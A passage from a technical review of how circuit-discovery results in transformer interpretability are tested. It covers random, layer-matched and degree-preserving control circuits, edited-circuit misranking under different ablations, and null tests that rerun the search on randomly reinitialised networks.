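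An exhaustive search is possible when circuits are tiny. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which uses additional training to concentrate a behaviour in a small circuit, tested every subset of edges in 19 circuits, 5,952 in total. The circuits with no removable edges had a median of three edges, and the others had a median of 6.5. In the worst case, the method kept 12 edges when three would have been enough. In the largest docstring circuit, no single edge had an effect above the study's threshold, though the edges may still have mattered jointly. The greater-than circuit has more than 10⁷⁰ subsets, which is too many to test.

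### Replacing a hand-set threshold

Researchers who prune circuits usually have to choose how large an effect must be to matter. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that find formulas to fit data, a circuit counts as minimal if ablating any of its components lowers performance by at least a fixed amount, δ_f. The discovery algorithm of Conmy and colleagues has a similar threshold, τ, for which they tried a range of values. A value that suits one task may be useless for another, since one task might be scored by a difference in logits and the other by a difference in probabilities.

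Shi and colleagues propose their minimality test as a principled way to set τ. With 10,000 reference edges, the threshold could be the 9,000th smallest effect, or a slightly lower one to allow for sampling error. The choice of 90% is still arbitrary, but it has the same meaning in every task. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* combines a single threshold on each edge's contribution with a statistical threshold that controls the chance of any false selection, as the Bonferroni correction does.

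The proposal is hard to use with the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, which starts from the full model and removes edges. The full model can't be inflated because it has no edges left to add. Early in the search, few edges would be available to add, and most of them would be ones the algorithm had just discarded for having small effects. It would be easier to apply the test to a finished candidate, remove its weakest edges in small batches, and draw new inflated circuits after each batch. This would also show when removing one edge makes its backup important.

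## Equal-size edge sets and layer-matched controls in studies of 2026

In Shi and colleagues' sufficiency test, a candidate circuit outperforms random circuits of its own size much more easily than larger ones. Three circuit studies from 2026 use random sets of equal size. They differ in which other properties the random sets share with the candidate, and this affects how to interpret a candidate that outperforms them.

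### A test that every circuit passes

In the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, the model reads a series of random words that ends by repeating the first five, and it has to predict the word that followed them the first time. The 75 circuits come from five models in Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers ran the discovery algorithm of Conmy and colleagues three times on words from each of four frequency bands and three times on a mixed set. Each circuit outperformed all 100 of its random edge sets, which the researchers drew evenly from the whole graph without requiring the edges to form paths.

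Comparing circuits with random edge sets doesn't distinguish a good circuit from a mediocre one when both beat the random sets. In the largest model, the circuits got 88% of the answers right on average. EAP-IG, a faster algorithm that ranks edges individually by gradients, produced sets of the same size that got 2% right. Each would probably outscore all of 100 random sets, because random sets score almost nothing. The researchers measured this for sets the size of the circuits' shared core, the edges that appear for all five word sets. In the largest model, the core alone got 12% right, while the random sets got less than 0.1%.

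The test can still reject edges that do nothing. Edges that appeared for only one of the five word sets reached at most about 0.1% accuracy on their own, no better than chance.

The researchers also computed z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a circuit's score lies from the random sets' average. Unlike a count of wins, a z-score can separate two circuits that both beat all 100 sets, but it becomes unstable when nearly all the random scores are zero. Suppose ten of the random sets each get one of the 225 test prompts right and the other 90 get none. A circuit with 88% accuracy then has a z-score of about 660, and one with 12% has about 90. If only one random set had got a prompt right, the first circuit's z-score would be about 1,990, three times as high, even though its accuracy was the same. KL divergence is a better basis for z-scores because it varies even among sets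 that get every answer wrong.

Circuits with different edges passed equally well. The researchers reran the algorithm on fresh words from the same frequency band. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits did about as well on each other's test prompts as on their own, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. Two runs still shared an average of 38.5% of the edges that either contained, compared with about 1.4% for two random sets of that size. Beating random sets therefore shows that each run found something useful, but it doesn't justify preferring one run's edges to another's.

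### Keeping a component's other edges

Scores also depend on what happens to edges that leave a chosen component but aren't in the circuit. Edge-level scoring ablates them. Source-level scoring, which Bayat Makou and colleagues describe as the usual practice, keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if at least one is in the circuit. Switching from edge-level to source-level scoring raised accuracy for the shared core of the largest model by 85 percentage points, from 12% to about 97%, compared with 22 points in the smallest model.

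Source-level scoring helps the random sets far more than the candidate, so applying it to both does not make the comparison fair. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and an MLP that run in parallel. A first-layer component has 392 outgoing edges, one to each of the 391 components in later layers and one to the output. A typical circuit in this model has about 2,280 of the 80,581 edges. A random set of that size almost certainly includes at least one of the component's 392 edges, and source-level scoring then restores the rest of them.

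Over the whole model, such a random set would keep the outgoing edges of about 90% of the components, and these make up 98.5% of all edges. It would be nearly the full model, except that it would lose most of the last layer, where each component has only one outgoing edge. The discovered circuits involve only 44% of the heads, and a circuit with 88% accuracy can gain at most 12 points. A candidate that easily beats random sets under edge-level scoring could score lower than the same sets under source-level scoring.

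Scoring only the candidate at source level would bias the test the other way, because the candidate alone would get extra edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues avoid both problems by using edge-level scores as their main measure.

### What a gap of 90 points measures

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* looks for the circuit that makes a model expect a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" and a thing or event after "The bridge was flooded by the". Its task score is the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus that of a similar number of inanimate nouns. The researchers ran the model on the "flooded" prompt while sending signals from the "inspected" prompt along the circuit's edges. Faithfulness is 0% if the score doesn't change and 100% if it reaches the full model's score on the "inspected" prompt.

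One 2026 study ranked edges with EAP-IG, tried a series of circuit sizes, and chose the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness. It reported how much this circuit's faithfulness exceeded that of random edge sets of the same size. Subtracting this gap from the circuit's faithfulness gives the faithfulness of the random sets.

| Model | Circuit's faithfulness | Gap over random sets | Random sets' faithfulness |
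|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 86.2% | 87.6 points | −1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.1% | 93.5 points | −1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.9% | 87.9 points | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 85.6% | 85.6 points | 0.0% |

The random sets scored about zero in every model, so the gaps add little information beyond the circuits' own scores. Llama has the largest gap mainly because its first circuit to pass 85% happened to reach 92%.

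The results rule out the possibility that any set of connections of this size would work. This matters because some of the circuits are large. The one in GPT-2 has 1,342 connections, or 12% of the total, if a head's query, key and value inputs count as one.

A random edge set can be the same size as a circuit but have a very different mix of connections. The GPT-2 circuit has 1,342 connections, or 3,188 edges if each attention head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. These counts imply that 923 connections lead into heads and 419, or 31%, lead into MLPs or the output. In the full model, only 10% of connections lead into MLPs or the output, so a random set has about a third as many of these as the circuit. The difference matters because the study found MLPs were consistently among the most important components. A random set with the same mix as the circuit would be a stricter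 control, and it might score above zero.

The animacy circuits were also much more stable than the copying circuits. Across three runs, any two animacy circuits for the same model shared at least 80% of their combined edges. Both studies' circuits easily beat their random sets, so this kind of test doesn't detect the difference in stability.

### Twenty edges against the next 180

The appendix of *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* describes a harder control for a different question, whether the highest-ranked edges are necessary. Cutting the top 20 edges from the full model almost eliminated its animacy preference. To check whether cutting 20 other important edges would have as large an effect, the researchers cut the edges ranked 21 to 200 in nine consecutive bands of 20. They also drew 100 random sets of 20 from the same range.

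The table shows the faithfulness that remained after each cut, where the intact model scores 1. The last two columns give the most damaging alternative of each kind.

| Model | Top 20 | Worst of nine bands | Worst of 100 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

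These control sets are a much stronger test than edges drawn from the whole model, nearly all of which the algorithm ranked below 200. Even so, none of them did nearly as much damage as the top 20 edges, so that level of damage is not typical of highly ranked edges.

The damage may not be specific to animacy, however. The connection from the input to the first MLP is among the highest-ranked in these models. Cutting it disturbs everything that depends on that MLP, probably including many other tasks. Cutting the top 20 edges of an unrelated task's circuit and measuring the effect on animacy would show how much of the damage is general.

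### Random sets with the same layers, and circuits for other tasks

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, include a more closely matched random control and circuits from other tasks. They trained eight-layer transformers to write short proofs in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics. Four of the nine tasks are atomic, meaning they use a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q. The other five combine rules, as in proving "(p and q) or r".

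Their question was whether the circuits for the simple rules can also carry out the combined tasks. For each combined task, they kept one of three sets of components and ablated the rest:

- the matched set, which joins the circuits for the rules that the task combines;
- a mismatched set, which joins circuits for other rules and overlaps little with the matched one;
- random sets matched for size, layer and "layer family", apparently the kind of component within each layer.

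They did this for three kinds of circuit. The core circuit is a compact set of MLP neurons and attention outputs. The support graph adds the components that read, route and write information around them. The pruning graph is the smallest tested set that keeps the model's error within a limit. They also compared an ordinary (dense) model with a sparse one in which 75% of the weights are zero. The table shows how often the model still made the right prediction.

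| Circuit and model | Matched | Mismatched | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core, dense | 92.6% | 77.4% | 29.8% |
| Core, sparse | 92.0% | 72.2% | 33.2% |
| Support, dense | 85.9% | 71.9% | 11.0% |
| Support, sparse | 88.4% | 68.0% | 9.5% |
| Pruning, dense | 93.7% | 89.3% | 13.3% |
| Pruning, sparse | 95.6% | 83.0% | 9.2% |

The random sets perform far above zero, unlike those in the other two studies, so they are a more useful reference. The mismatched sets are a more revealing control because they achieve between 66% and 95% of the matched sets' advantage over random, depending on the row. Most of that advantage therefore comes from something that circuits for different proof rules share, and only the rest depends on having the right rules.

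Sheng and Fu suggest that the common part handles the format of the prompts. Their models do depend heavily on format. One group of models averaged 96% accuracy on familiar prompts but only 3% when the goal came first, and 1% when the prompts used different labels. If Sheng and Fu had compared the matched circuits only with random ones, they could easily have mistaken a gap of more than 80 points for evidence that the circuits implement specific rules.

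The description of the random control does not make clear whether each random set matches all three features or the reported figure is an average over three kinds of set, each matched on one feature. If it is an average, sets matched on all three features could score well above it. Separate figures for each kind of set would show which feature matters most.

### How a closer match changes the result

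In the same paper, a closer match reverses a conclusion, though one about the overlap between circuits rather than their faithfulness. Sheng and Fu took the ten highest-scoring groups of connections in a dense model and in a sparse one. On average, the two lists shared 16.3% of the groups that appeared in either. Random lists of the same length shared 12.6%, which was significantly less (p = 0.040). When Sheng and Fu made high-scoring groups more likely to enter the random lists, those lists shared 15.5%, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.319). The apparent similarity between the two models could be due to a few groups that score highly in both.

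Comparison with a random control can also fail to reveal a flaw in how researchers selected the candidate. Two models' lists of their top ten attention heads overlapped by 66.6%, against 19.9% for random lists (p < 0.001). But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by taking heads in a fixed order, so it tended to pick the same ones in both models. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap to 2.8%. The random lists hadn't gone through the tie-breaking step, so comparing against them couldn't show its effect.

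Matched controls are just as important when researchers remove components. Sheng and Fu call a component a bridge node if it belongs to the circuit for a combined task but not to the circuits for its separate rules. For the task "(p and q) or (r and s)" in the sparse model, removing all 20,415 bridge nodes reduced accuracy from 99% to 46% and barely affected the simple tasks. This suggests that the bridge nodes are especially important, but testing that requires a matched control.

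The researchers drew samples of 5,959 bridge nodes and samples of as many other nodes with the same mix of layers, component types and selection scores. Accuracy was 79% to 86% after removing the bridge nodes, but 0% on the combined task and both simple ones after removing the others. The pattern was similar for the other four combined tasks. The bridge nodes are thus less important than comparable nodes, and they differ from them in that removing them does little harm to the simple tasks.

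### What each control rules out

Each feature that random circuits share with the candidate removes one possible explanation for the candidate's success.

| What the random circuits share with the candidate | What can no longer explain a win |
|---|---|
| Size | The candidate simply has enough edges |
| Size and complete paths | Its edges connect the input to the output, while scattered edges mostly don't |
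| Size, complete paths, and spread over layers and component types | It draws on a useful region of the model, such as the late MLPs |
| The number of edges into and out of every component | It contains the right components, however they are connected |

The copying and animacy studies match their random circuits to the candidate only in size. Shi and colleagues also build their random circuits from complete paths, but the random walk determines their spread over layers, regardless of the candidate. Sheng and Fu match layers, but they sample components rather than edges, which makes broken paths less of a concern. None of the three 2026 circuit studies reports a control that preserves each component's degree, which is its number of incoming and outgoing edges.

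Such a control is easy to construct by repeatedly picking two of the candidate's edges and exchanging their destinations, so that A→B and C→D become A→D and C→B. An exchange is allowed if both new edges exist in the model and neither is already in the circuit. After many exchanges, every component has as many inputs and outputs as before, but they connect it to different components.

Rewiring this way also preserves the other features in the table. The size and the spread over layers can't change. If every edge of the candidate lies on a complete path from the model's input to its output, the same is true after rewiring. Each component in between still has both incoming and outgoing edges, so one can trace any edge back to the input and forward to the output.

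A degree-matched test works only with edge-level scoring. Rewiring doesn't change which components have outgoing edges, and source-level scoring restores all the outgoing edges of those components, so the candidate would always tie with its rewired versions.

Outside circuit research, Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, used this control to test whether the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system helps an artificial network learn to detect motion. Most of the fly network's initial advantage over a random network of the same size came from the starting weights. When both networks started from weights trained on the fly's wiring, the fly network had lower error after five training steps (0.51 against 0.70) and lower average activity (0.66 against 1.86). Starting both from the same random weights removed the advantage in error and reduced the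 difference in activity to 0.03. That remaining difference disappeared when Dhiman compared the fly network with degree-matched ones. However, the rewiring was light, with 250,000 exchanges among 1.5 million edges, so about 70% of the edges probably stayed in place. A more thoroughly rewired network might still differ from the fly's.

Another problem is that small circuits may have very few possible rewirings. A circuit that consists of a single path has none, since any exchange would create an edge that runs backward or from a component to itself. A circuit with fewer than 19 distinct rewirings can't reach a Monte Carlo p-value of 0.05 even if it beats them all. Researchers would then have to preserve less of the circuit's structure, for example only the number of edges between each pair of layers, and accept that the choice of components could explain a win.

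## Random edits of a known circuit

Besides rewiring a circuit's components, another way to get a close comparison is to keep most of the circuit's edges and replace the rest at random. Geng and colleagues made about 2,400 edited circuits this way to test whether faithfulness scores rank circuits correctly. They don't present the edited circuits as a null distribution, but their results can be read as one because they show how a known circuit ranks among close variants of itself.

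### Making the edits

The researchers edited each circuit by removing k of its components at random and adding k random components from outside it, which kept its size the same. They made 30 versions with one component replaced, and 30 each with 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 75% replaced. For the 963-edge IOI circuit, that meant replacing 1, 48, 96, 193, 482 or 722 edges. They also edited the greater-than and docstring circuits, and replaced whole heads in an eight-head circuit in GPT-2 small that predicts the letters of an acronym.

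Ten more circuits with known mechanisms come from *InterpBench*, for which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to carry out given programs with chosen components. During training, they replaced the activations of the other components with values from other inputs and penalised any change in the output. The models therefore learned not to rely on those components for information about the input.

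InterpBench defines its circuits by component, so Geng and colleagues had to convert them into edges. They kept every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, which turned 30 listed edges into 587 in one task. Some of the extra edges may have little effect, in which case many random edits only swap one unimportant edge for another.

### Misranking

Geng and colleagues measured each circuit's faithfulness and agreement. Faithfulness is the negative KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, which they calculated separately under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation. Agreement is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's or, for greater-than, the share that are valid end years. They always measured agreement under resampling, with stored signals from three different prompts. A misranking is a pair of circuits in which the more faithful one has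 the lower agreement.

Under resampling, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on the four language-model tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. A score unrelated to agreement would misrank about half of all pairs, apart from ties.

These rates are low partly because many of the pairs are easy to rank, such as a circuit with one edge replaced and a circuit with 722 replaced. Among IOI circuits with a single replaced edge, 26% of pairs were misranked, compared with 6.1% over all pairs. Among greater-than circuits with 10% of their edges replaced, 20% of pairs were misranked.

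Many misrankings also involve tiny differences in agreement. On the language-model tasks under resampling, the median gap was one percentage point. A single prompt can produce that gap if one circuit gets it wrong with all three sets of stored signals. Faithfulness and agreement come from different prompts, so even an excellent score would misrank some pairs this close. Of the 2,879 misrankings, 333 had a gap of at least five points, and chance is a less convincing explanation for those.

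Misrankings were also common among circuits that discovery algorithms found on the language-model tasks. The rate under resampling ranged from 13.2% for Edge-SP, which uses optimisation to learn which edges to keep, to 24.4% for EAP-IG. These rates are closer to the 20% and 26% above than to the overall rates, possibly because an algorithm's circuits for one task tend to be similar in quality, as do edited circuits with the same number of replacements. The average gap in agreement was between 0.9 and 2 points.

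### The IOI circuit among its own variants

To use the edited circuits as a reference distribution, one would count how many are less faithful than the original. The misranking counts give nearly the same information for all but the smallest edits of the IOI circuit, because the original agrees with the model on 99% of answers and most circuits with 5% or more of their edges replaced agree less often. For these edits, a misranking means that an edited circuit is more faithful than the original.

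The last three columns show how many of 30 comparisons with the original were misrankings.

| IOI edges replaced | Average agreement | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 94.7% | 2 | 25 | 4 |
| 10% | 87.0% | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| 20% | 66.2% | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 53.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 47.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all 180 comparisons, the misranking rate was 4.4% under resampling, 33.9% under mean ablation and 3.9% under zero ablation. The first row can't be converted into a quantile, because many circuits with one replaced edge probably have the same agreement as the original, and ties never count as misrankings.

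In the second row, the original scores better than about 28 of the 30 edited circuits under resampling but only about five under mean ablation, so its quantile falls from roughly 0.93 to 0.17 even though the circuits are the same. The choice of ablation can also change the result of a sufficiency test. With 30 random circuits and a target of 0.9, a candidate must score better than all 30 to pass. Against the circuits with 20% of their edges replaced, the original would pass under resampling and zero ablation but fail under mean ablation.

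The poor rank under mean ablation may be due to overshooting, which Miller and colleagues saw when they ran the IOI circuit with mean ablation of edges. A circuit that is too confident has a poor KL score even if it picks the right names. Replacing a few edges could reduce that confidence, bringing the circuit's probabilities closer to the model's but making it pick the wrong name more often.

The results for another score fit this explanation. Geng and colleagues also ranked circuits by logit difference, counting higher values as better even above the model's own value. With this score, misrankings fell from 61 of 180 to nine under mean ablation but rose from seven to 142 under zero ablation, so neither score is reliable under every ablation.

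### Greater-than under zero ablation

For greater-than, switching from resampling to zero ablation raised the misranking rate among edited circuits from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than chance. In comparisons with the original circuit, misrankings rose from 3 to 100 out of 180. With half of the edges replaced, 26 of 30 comparisons were misrankings, even though these edited circuits gave a valid year only 56% of the time on average, compared with 99.7% for the original.

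Miller and colleagues argued that, under zero ablation, a greater-than circuit must itself compute that a year comes next. The KL score covers the whole vocabulary, so a circuit without this information scores poorly however well it compares years. Some of the random edges in the edited circuits may restore this information by chance.

The same thing happened in an InterpBench task where the true mechanism is known. Out of 180 comparisons between the true circuit and an edited version, two were misranked under resampling, none under mean ablation and 129 under zero ablation. When Geng and colleagues replaced 75% of the true circuit's edges, all 30 comparisons were misranked under zero ablation, although the edited circuits agreed with the model on only about 11% of answers.

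The training method may explain this. Gupta and colleagues note that components outside the circuit can still contribute a constant signal to the output. Of the three ablations, only zero ablation removes this signal, and the true circuit may not work without it.

The greater-than circuit passed Shi and colleagues' sufficiency test under STR, so these results don't undermine that finding. Shi and colleagues tested the induction circuit with zero ablation, so its rank could depend more on constant signals.

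### Context distortion

The components of a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model as well as from each other. Ablation replaces the outside signals, so the components receive combinations of inputs that may never occur in the intact model. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. A circuit that is less affected by it can get a better faithfulness score than another circuit, even if it reproduces the model's answers less well.

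An earlier paper, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), separates two effects of replacing a signal: deletion, which removes information the model needs, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives contradictory signals. To minimize spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, this did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling from an arbitrary IOI prompt. They attribute the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing.

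When the stored signals came from the same prompt with different names, the figure was 89%, so there was little extra damage for the typical component. This gives some support to methods such as STR, but it comes from ablating one component at a time. Testing a small circuit requires ablating nearly everything else at once, and Li and Janson found that for whole circuits, their constants did much less damage than signals from name-swapped prompts.

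To test whether context distortion causes misrankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that were misranked on two separate sets of prompts. Each pair included at least one circuit found by a discovery algorithm. They restored some of the intact model's signals on edges outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. They tried ten random selections of the components that receive replaced signals at each of five levels, from 80% down to 5%. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, a 5% selection was enough, typically restoring 17 edges into a single component.

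The experiment shows that signals outside a circuit can decide which of two circuits ranks higher. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original error, because the search allowed up to 50 attempts per case and looked only for corrections, and the researchers didn't run matched random controls. One such control would restore the same edges with signals from yet another prompt. Another would apply the search to correctly ranked pairs. If the search could reverse most of those rankings too, the results would show that rankings are fragile, but not that intact signals make them more accurate.

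Flaws in the score used to rank circuits also affect a circuit's rank among random circuits. Even when every circuit is scored under the same ablation, the replaced signals may suit some circuits better than others. Drawing more random circuits makes the estimated rank more precise but doesn't remove this distortion.

### How far agreement can be trusted

Agreement is also measured with ablation, so a misranking under mean or zero ablation is a conflict between two altered versions of the model. The conflict alone doesn't show which version is closer to the intact model. For example, the docstring circuit's agreement is only 34% in the experiments of Geng and colleagues, but agreement depends heavily on the type of ablation. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that, on prompts the model gets right, the circuit gave the same answer 77.1% of the time under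 mean ablation and 47.2% under resampling.

This objection applies less to the InterpBench results, because the mechanism there is known independently of any score. The misrankings under resampling are also more informative than the others, because both measurements use the same kind of ablation.

A circuit can also reach high agreement with the model by doing the task well instead of imitating the model. Zhang and colleagues separately examined the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. Under mean ablation, IOI circuits from four sources matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. On one of their test sets, the model got 225 of 26,000 prompts wrong, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with it on 99.1% of prompts while reproducing none of its errors. Agreement of 99% on IOI is therefore weak evidence that a circuit works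 the way the model does.

### Near neighbours and the whole graph

Random circuits drawn from the whole graph test whether a candidate circuit is more faithful than an arbitrary set of edges. Testing whether its exact components matter requires random circuits close to the candidate, such as copies with a few edges replaced. A random set of 963 edges from GPT-2 small shares about 29 edges with the IOI circuit on average, so it resembles a copy of that circuit with 97% of its edges replaced. A copy with 5% replaced still has 915 of the original edges.

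The IOI results suggest that the test is hard almost entirely because of the small edits. With half of the edges replaced, agreement is already close to the 50% that guessing between the two names would give. Beating those circuits is probably not much harder than beating random sets from the whole graph, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that all 75 of their circuits did that.

Comparing a circuit with very small edits of itself can be too strict a test. About half of the greater-than circuit's edges are dispensable, so replacing one edge at random has about a one-half chance of removing an edge that didn't matter. The edited circuit may then tie with the original or do slightly better by luck. Requiring the original to outperform 90% of such circuits would fail it for having spare edges, which the minimality test measures more directly.

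A circuit could beat every near neighbour and still not be the only good one. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, two runs of the discovery algorithm found circuits that worked about equally well, yet if the circuits are the same size, about 44% of the edges in one would have to be replaced to get the other. Random edits are very unlikely to find such alternatives. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that an exhaustive search in very small networks found several different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour with no errors.

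Near neighbours also violate the Monte Carlo p-value's assumption that the candidate could have been drawn in the same way as the random circuits, because every random circuit here is an edit of the candidate. Many ordinary circuits might also be better than their own near neighbours.

*Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) describes a remedy by the statisticians Besag and Clifford. For circuits, this would mean editing the candidate once to get a hidden starting point, then editing that starting point separately to produce each random circuit. The candidate and the random circuits would then all be the same number of edits from the starting point. For IOI with 48 replacements per edit, the random circuits would share about 869 edges with the candidate, similar to the overlap after a 10% edit.

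Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2016) offer another solution in *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing*. They used it to test whether Pennsylvania's congressional districts were unusually partisan, starting from the existing map and making a long series of small random changes. If the original is among the most extreme fraction ε of the maps in the series, the p-value is √(2ε). A circuit would have to be the most faithful of 800 in such a series to reach p = 0.05, compared with the most faithful of 20 when the other 19 are independent draws.

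With random edge swaps, both methods test the null hypothesis that the candidate is a random draw from all edge sets of its size. A significant result would therefore answer the whole-graph question, even though the comparison uses only near neighbours of the candidate. For judging whether the exact components matter, the share of edited circuits that the candidate beats at each edit size is more useful as a descriptive statistic than as a p-value.

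## Running the search on randomised networks

Researchers usually find a candidate circuit by searching for a faithful one, by hand or with an algorithm, but they draw random circuits without any search. The candidate would therefore tend to be more faithful than random circuits even in a network that contains no mechanism for the task. Researchers can run the same search on networks with random weights to measure how much of this advantage comes from the search.

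### The best of 1,000 random circuits

Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 random circuits, picks the most faithful one and tests it against 100 fresh circuits from the same procedure. The most faithful of all 1,100 circuits is among the original 1,000 with probability 1,000/1,100, so the chosen circuit beats all 100 fresh circuits about 91% of the time. It falls short of the 96 wins required by the sufficiency test only about six times in a million.

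If the scores reflect real differences between circuits, the sufficiency test gives the right answer here, because the candidate is more faithful than about 99.9% of random circuits. But every distribution has a top 0.1%, whether or not a small part of the network is responsible for the task. The Monte Carlo p-value is wrong, because it assumes that the researcher drew the candidate in the same way as the random circuits. It would be 1/101 about 91% of the time, rather than once in 101 times.

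The first of two partial remedies is to score all the circuits on prompts that the search didn't use, as Hsu and colleagues did for CD-T. This removes the part of the candidate's advantage that comes from the search prompts happening to favour it. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, with half of their variance coming from real differences between circuits and half from the choice of prompts. The best of 1,000 circuits on the original prompts would then beat about 89% of random circuits on fresh prompts, on average. That figure would be 50% if the original differences came entirely from the choice of prompts, and 99.9% if they were all real, in which case fresh prompts wouldn't help.

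The second remedy is to search for the reference circuits too. The researcher could draw 100 more batches of 1,000 circuits and keep the best circuit from each. The original candidate would then be one of 101 circuits chosen by equal searches, and it would beat at least 96 of the other 100 only about 5% of the time.

This is harder with a discovery algorithm, since rerunning it on the same network and prompts usually produces the same circuit. Something else has to change between runs, such as the network.

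### The same method on a network that learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025 (revised in 2026), proposes a general test of this kind for any method that produces an explanation of a network, including circuit discovery.

1. Run the method on the trained network and score the explanation. For a circuit, the score could be its faithfulness.
2. Create a set of null networks, for example by replacing all the trained weights with random ones.
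3. Run the whole method again on each null network and score each result in the same way.
4. Count how many null networks score at least as high as the trained one, and convert the count into a Monte Carlo p-value.

Because every network gets its own search, the search inflates the scores of the null networks as well as that of the trained one.

Replacing all the weights is only one way to create a null. The paper lists several others, and each suits a different question.

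| Null | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights reinitialised | The architecture | Would the method find something in a network that has learned nothing? |
| Some blocks of layers reinitialised | Everything learned elsewhere, such as the word embeddings | Do these layers contribute anything, or was the information already there? |
| Activations rotated at random | The distances between activations | Does the result depend on particular directions, such as those of single neurons? |
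| Labels shuffled | The network and its inputs | Does the result depend on the real link between inputs and answers? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The architecture and the early training | Had the result already appeared at that stage of training? |

Several of these nulls take at most one run of the network to create. Testing circuit discovery against them takes more compute, because the search also has to run on each null network.

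### Film reviews and random layers

The paper's experiments test probes instead of circuits. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from a network's internal activations. Researchers often take a probe's success as a sign that the network represents the property that the label describes.

In the main experiment, the researchers ran 1,000 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an early transformer language model, and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict whether the review was positive or negative. They did the same with 100 reinitialised versions of BERT. The trained model's probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the reinitialised networks.

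A random network can do well here because it still gives each word its own pattern of activity, so the average over a sentence depends on which words are in it. The probe can then learn from the labelled examples which patterns tend to go with good reviews. Accuracy better than guessing is therefore poor evidence that the trained layers computed sentiment. BERT's layers may still contain information about sentiment, and the later layers did show a growing advantage over the random ones.

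Two further experiments had more mixed results. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the reinitialised networks. To test for the location of places, the researchers randomised the layers of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model but kept its trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and still explained about 38% after passing through all the random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the end of the model their lead over the random layers was clearly significant. The useful comparison in all three experiments is how much the trained network adds to what a random one already provides.

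These results don't apply directly to circuits. A probe has its own weights, which it learns from labels, so it can do part of the task itself, whereas a circuit search can only choose which of the network's existing connections to keep.

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes an algorithm that leaves a network's random weights unchanged and only selects which to use. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the selected parts of sufficiently wide and deep random networks classified images as well as the full networks did after training. However, the algorithm selects individual weights, and GPT-2 small has more than 100 million of those but only 32,491 edges between components. An edge search therefore has far fewer parts to choose from and may not be able to find a random circuit that performs a task in the same way.

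The result also depends on the goal of the search. A search for correct answers may find a circuit that can do the task even though the full random network can't, whereas a search for faithfulness selects for circuits that behave like the full network, including its inability to do the task.

### Testing the edges and testing the method

Comparing a circuit with random circuits in the same trained model keeps the weights fixed, so it tests the choice of edges. Running the search on reinitialised networks tests whether the method would find a seemingly faithful circuit even when the weights are random. A method can pass either test and fail the other.

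If training spreads a task so widely that most moderately sized circuits can perform it, a discovered circuit would score far above any circuit in a reinitialised network, but no better than random circuits in the trained model. If instead a search can always find a few unusually faithful edges, even in a random network, the discovered circuit would beat every random circuit in the trained model, but circuits found by the same search in reinitialised networks would also beat the random circuits in those networks.

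One could combine the two tests by running the search on the trained network and on 20 reinitialised ones, then ranking each resulting circuit against 100 random circuits from its own network. If the circuits from most of the reinitialised networks also beat all 100 random circuits (a clean sweep), then a clean sweep in the trained network shows only that the search works. This check would be useful for the Pythia copying circuits, which all had clean sweeps.

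### A network with no behaviour to explain

One objection to this test is that a random network doesn't do the task, so a circuit has nothing to reproduce. How serious this objection is depends on the score.

On the IOI task, the trained model's average logit difference is 3.56, and the circuit of Wang and colleagues misses it by 0.46. A reinitialised network might have a logit difference of 0.02 and contain a circuit with a logit difference of 0.05, a gap of only 0.03. By distance, that circuit is far more faithful than the IOI circuit, but only because its logit difference and the network's are both close to zero.

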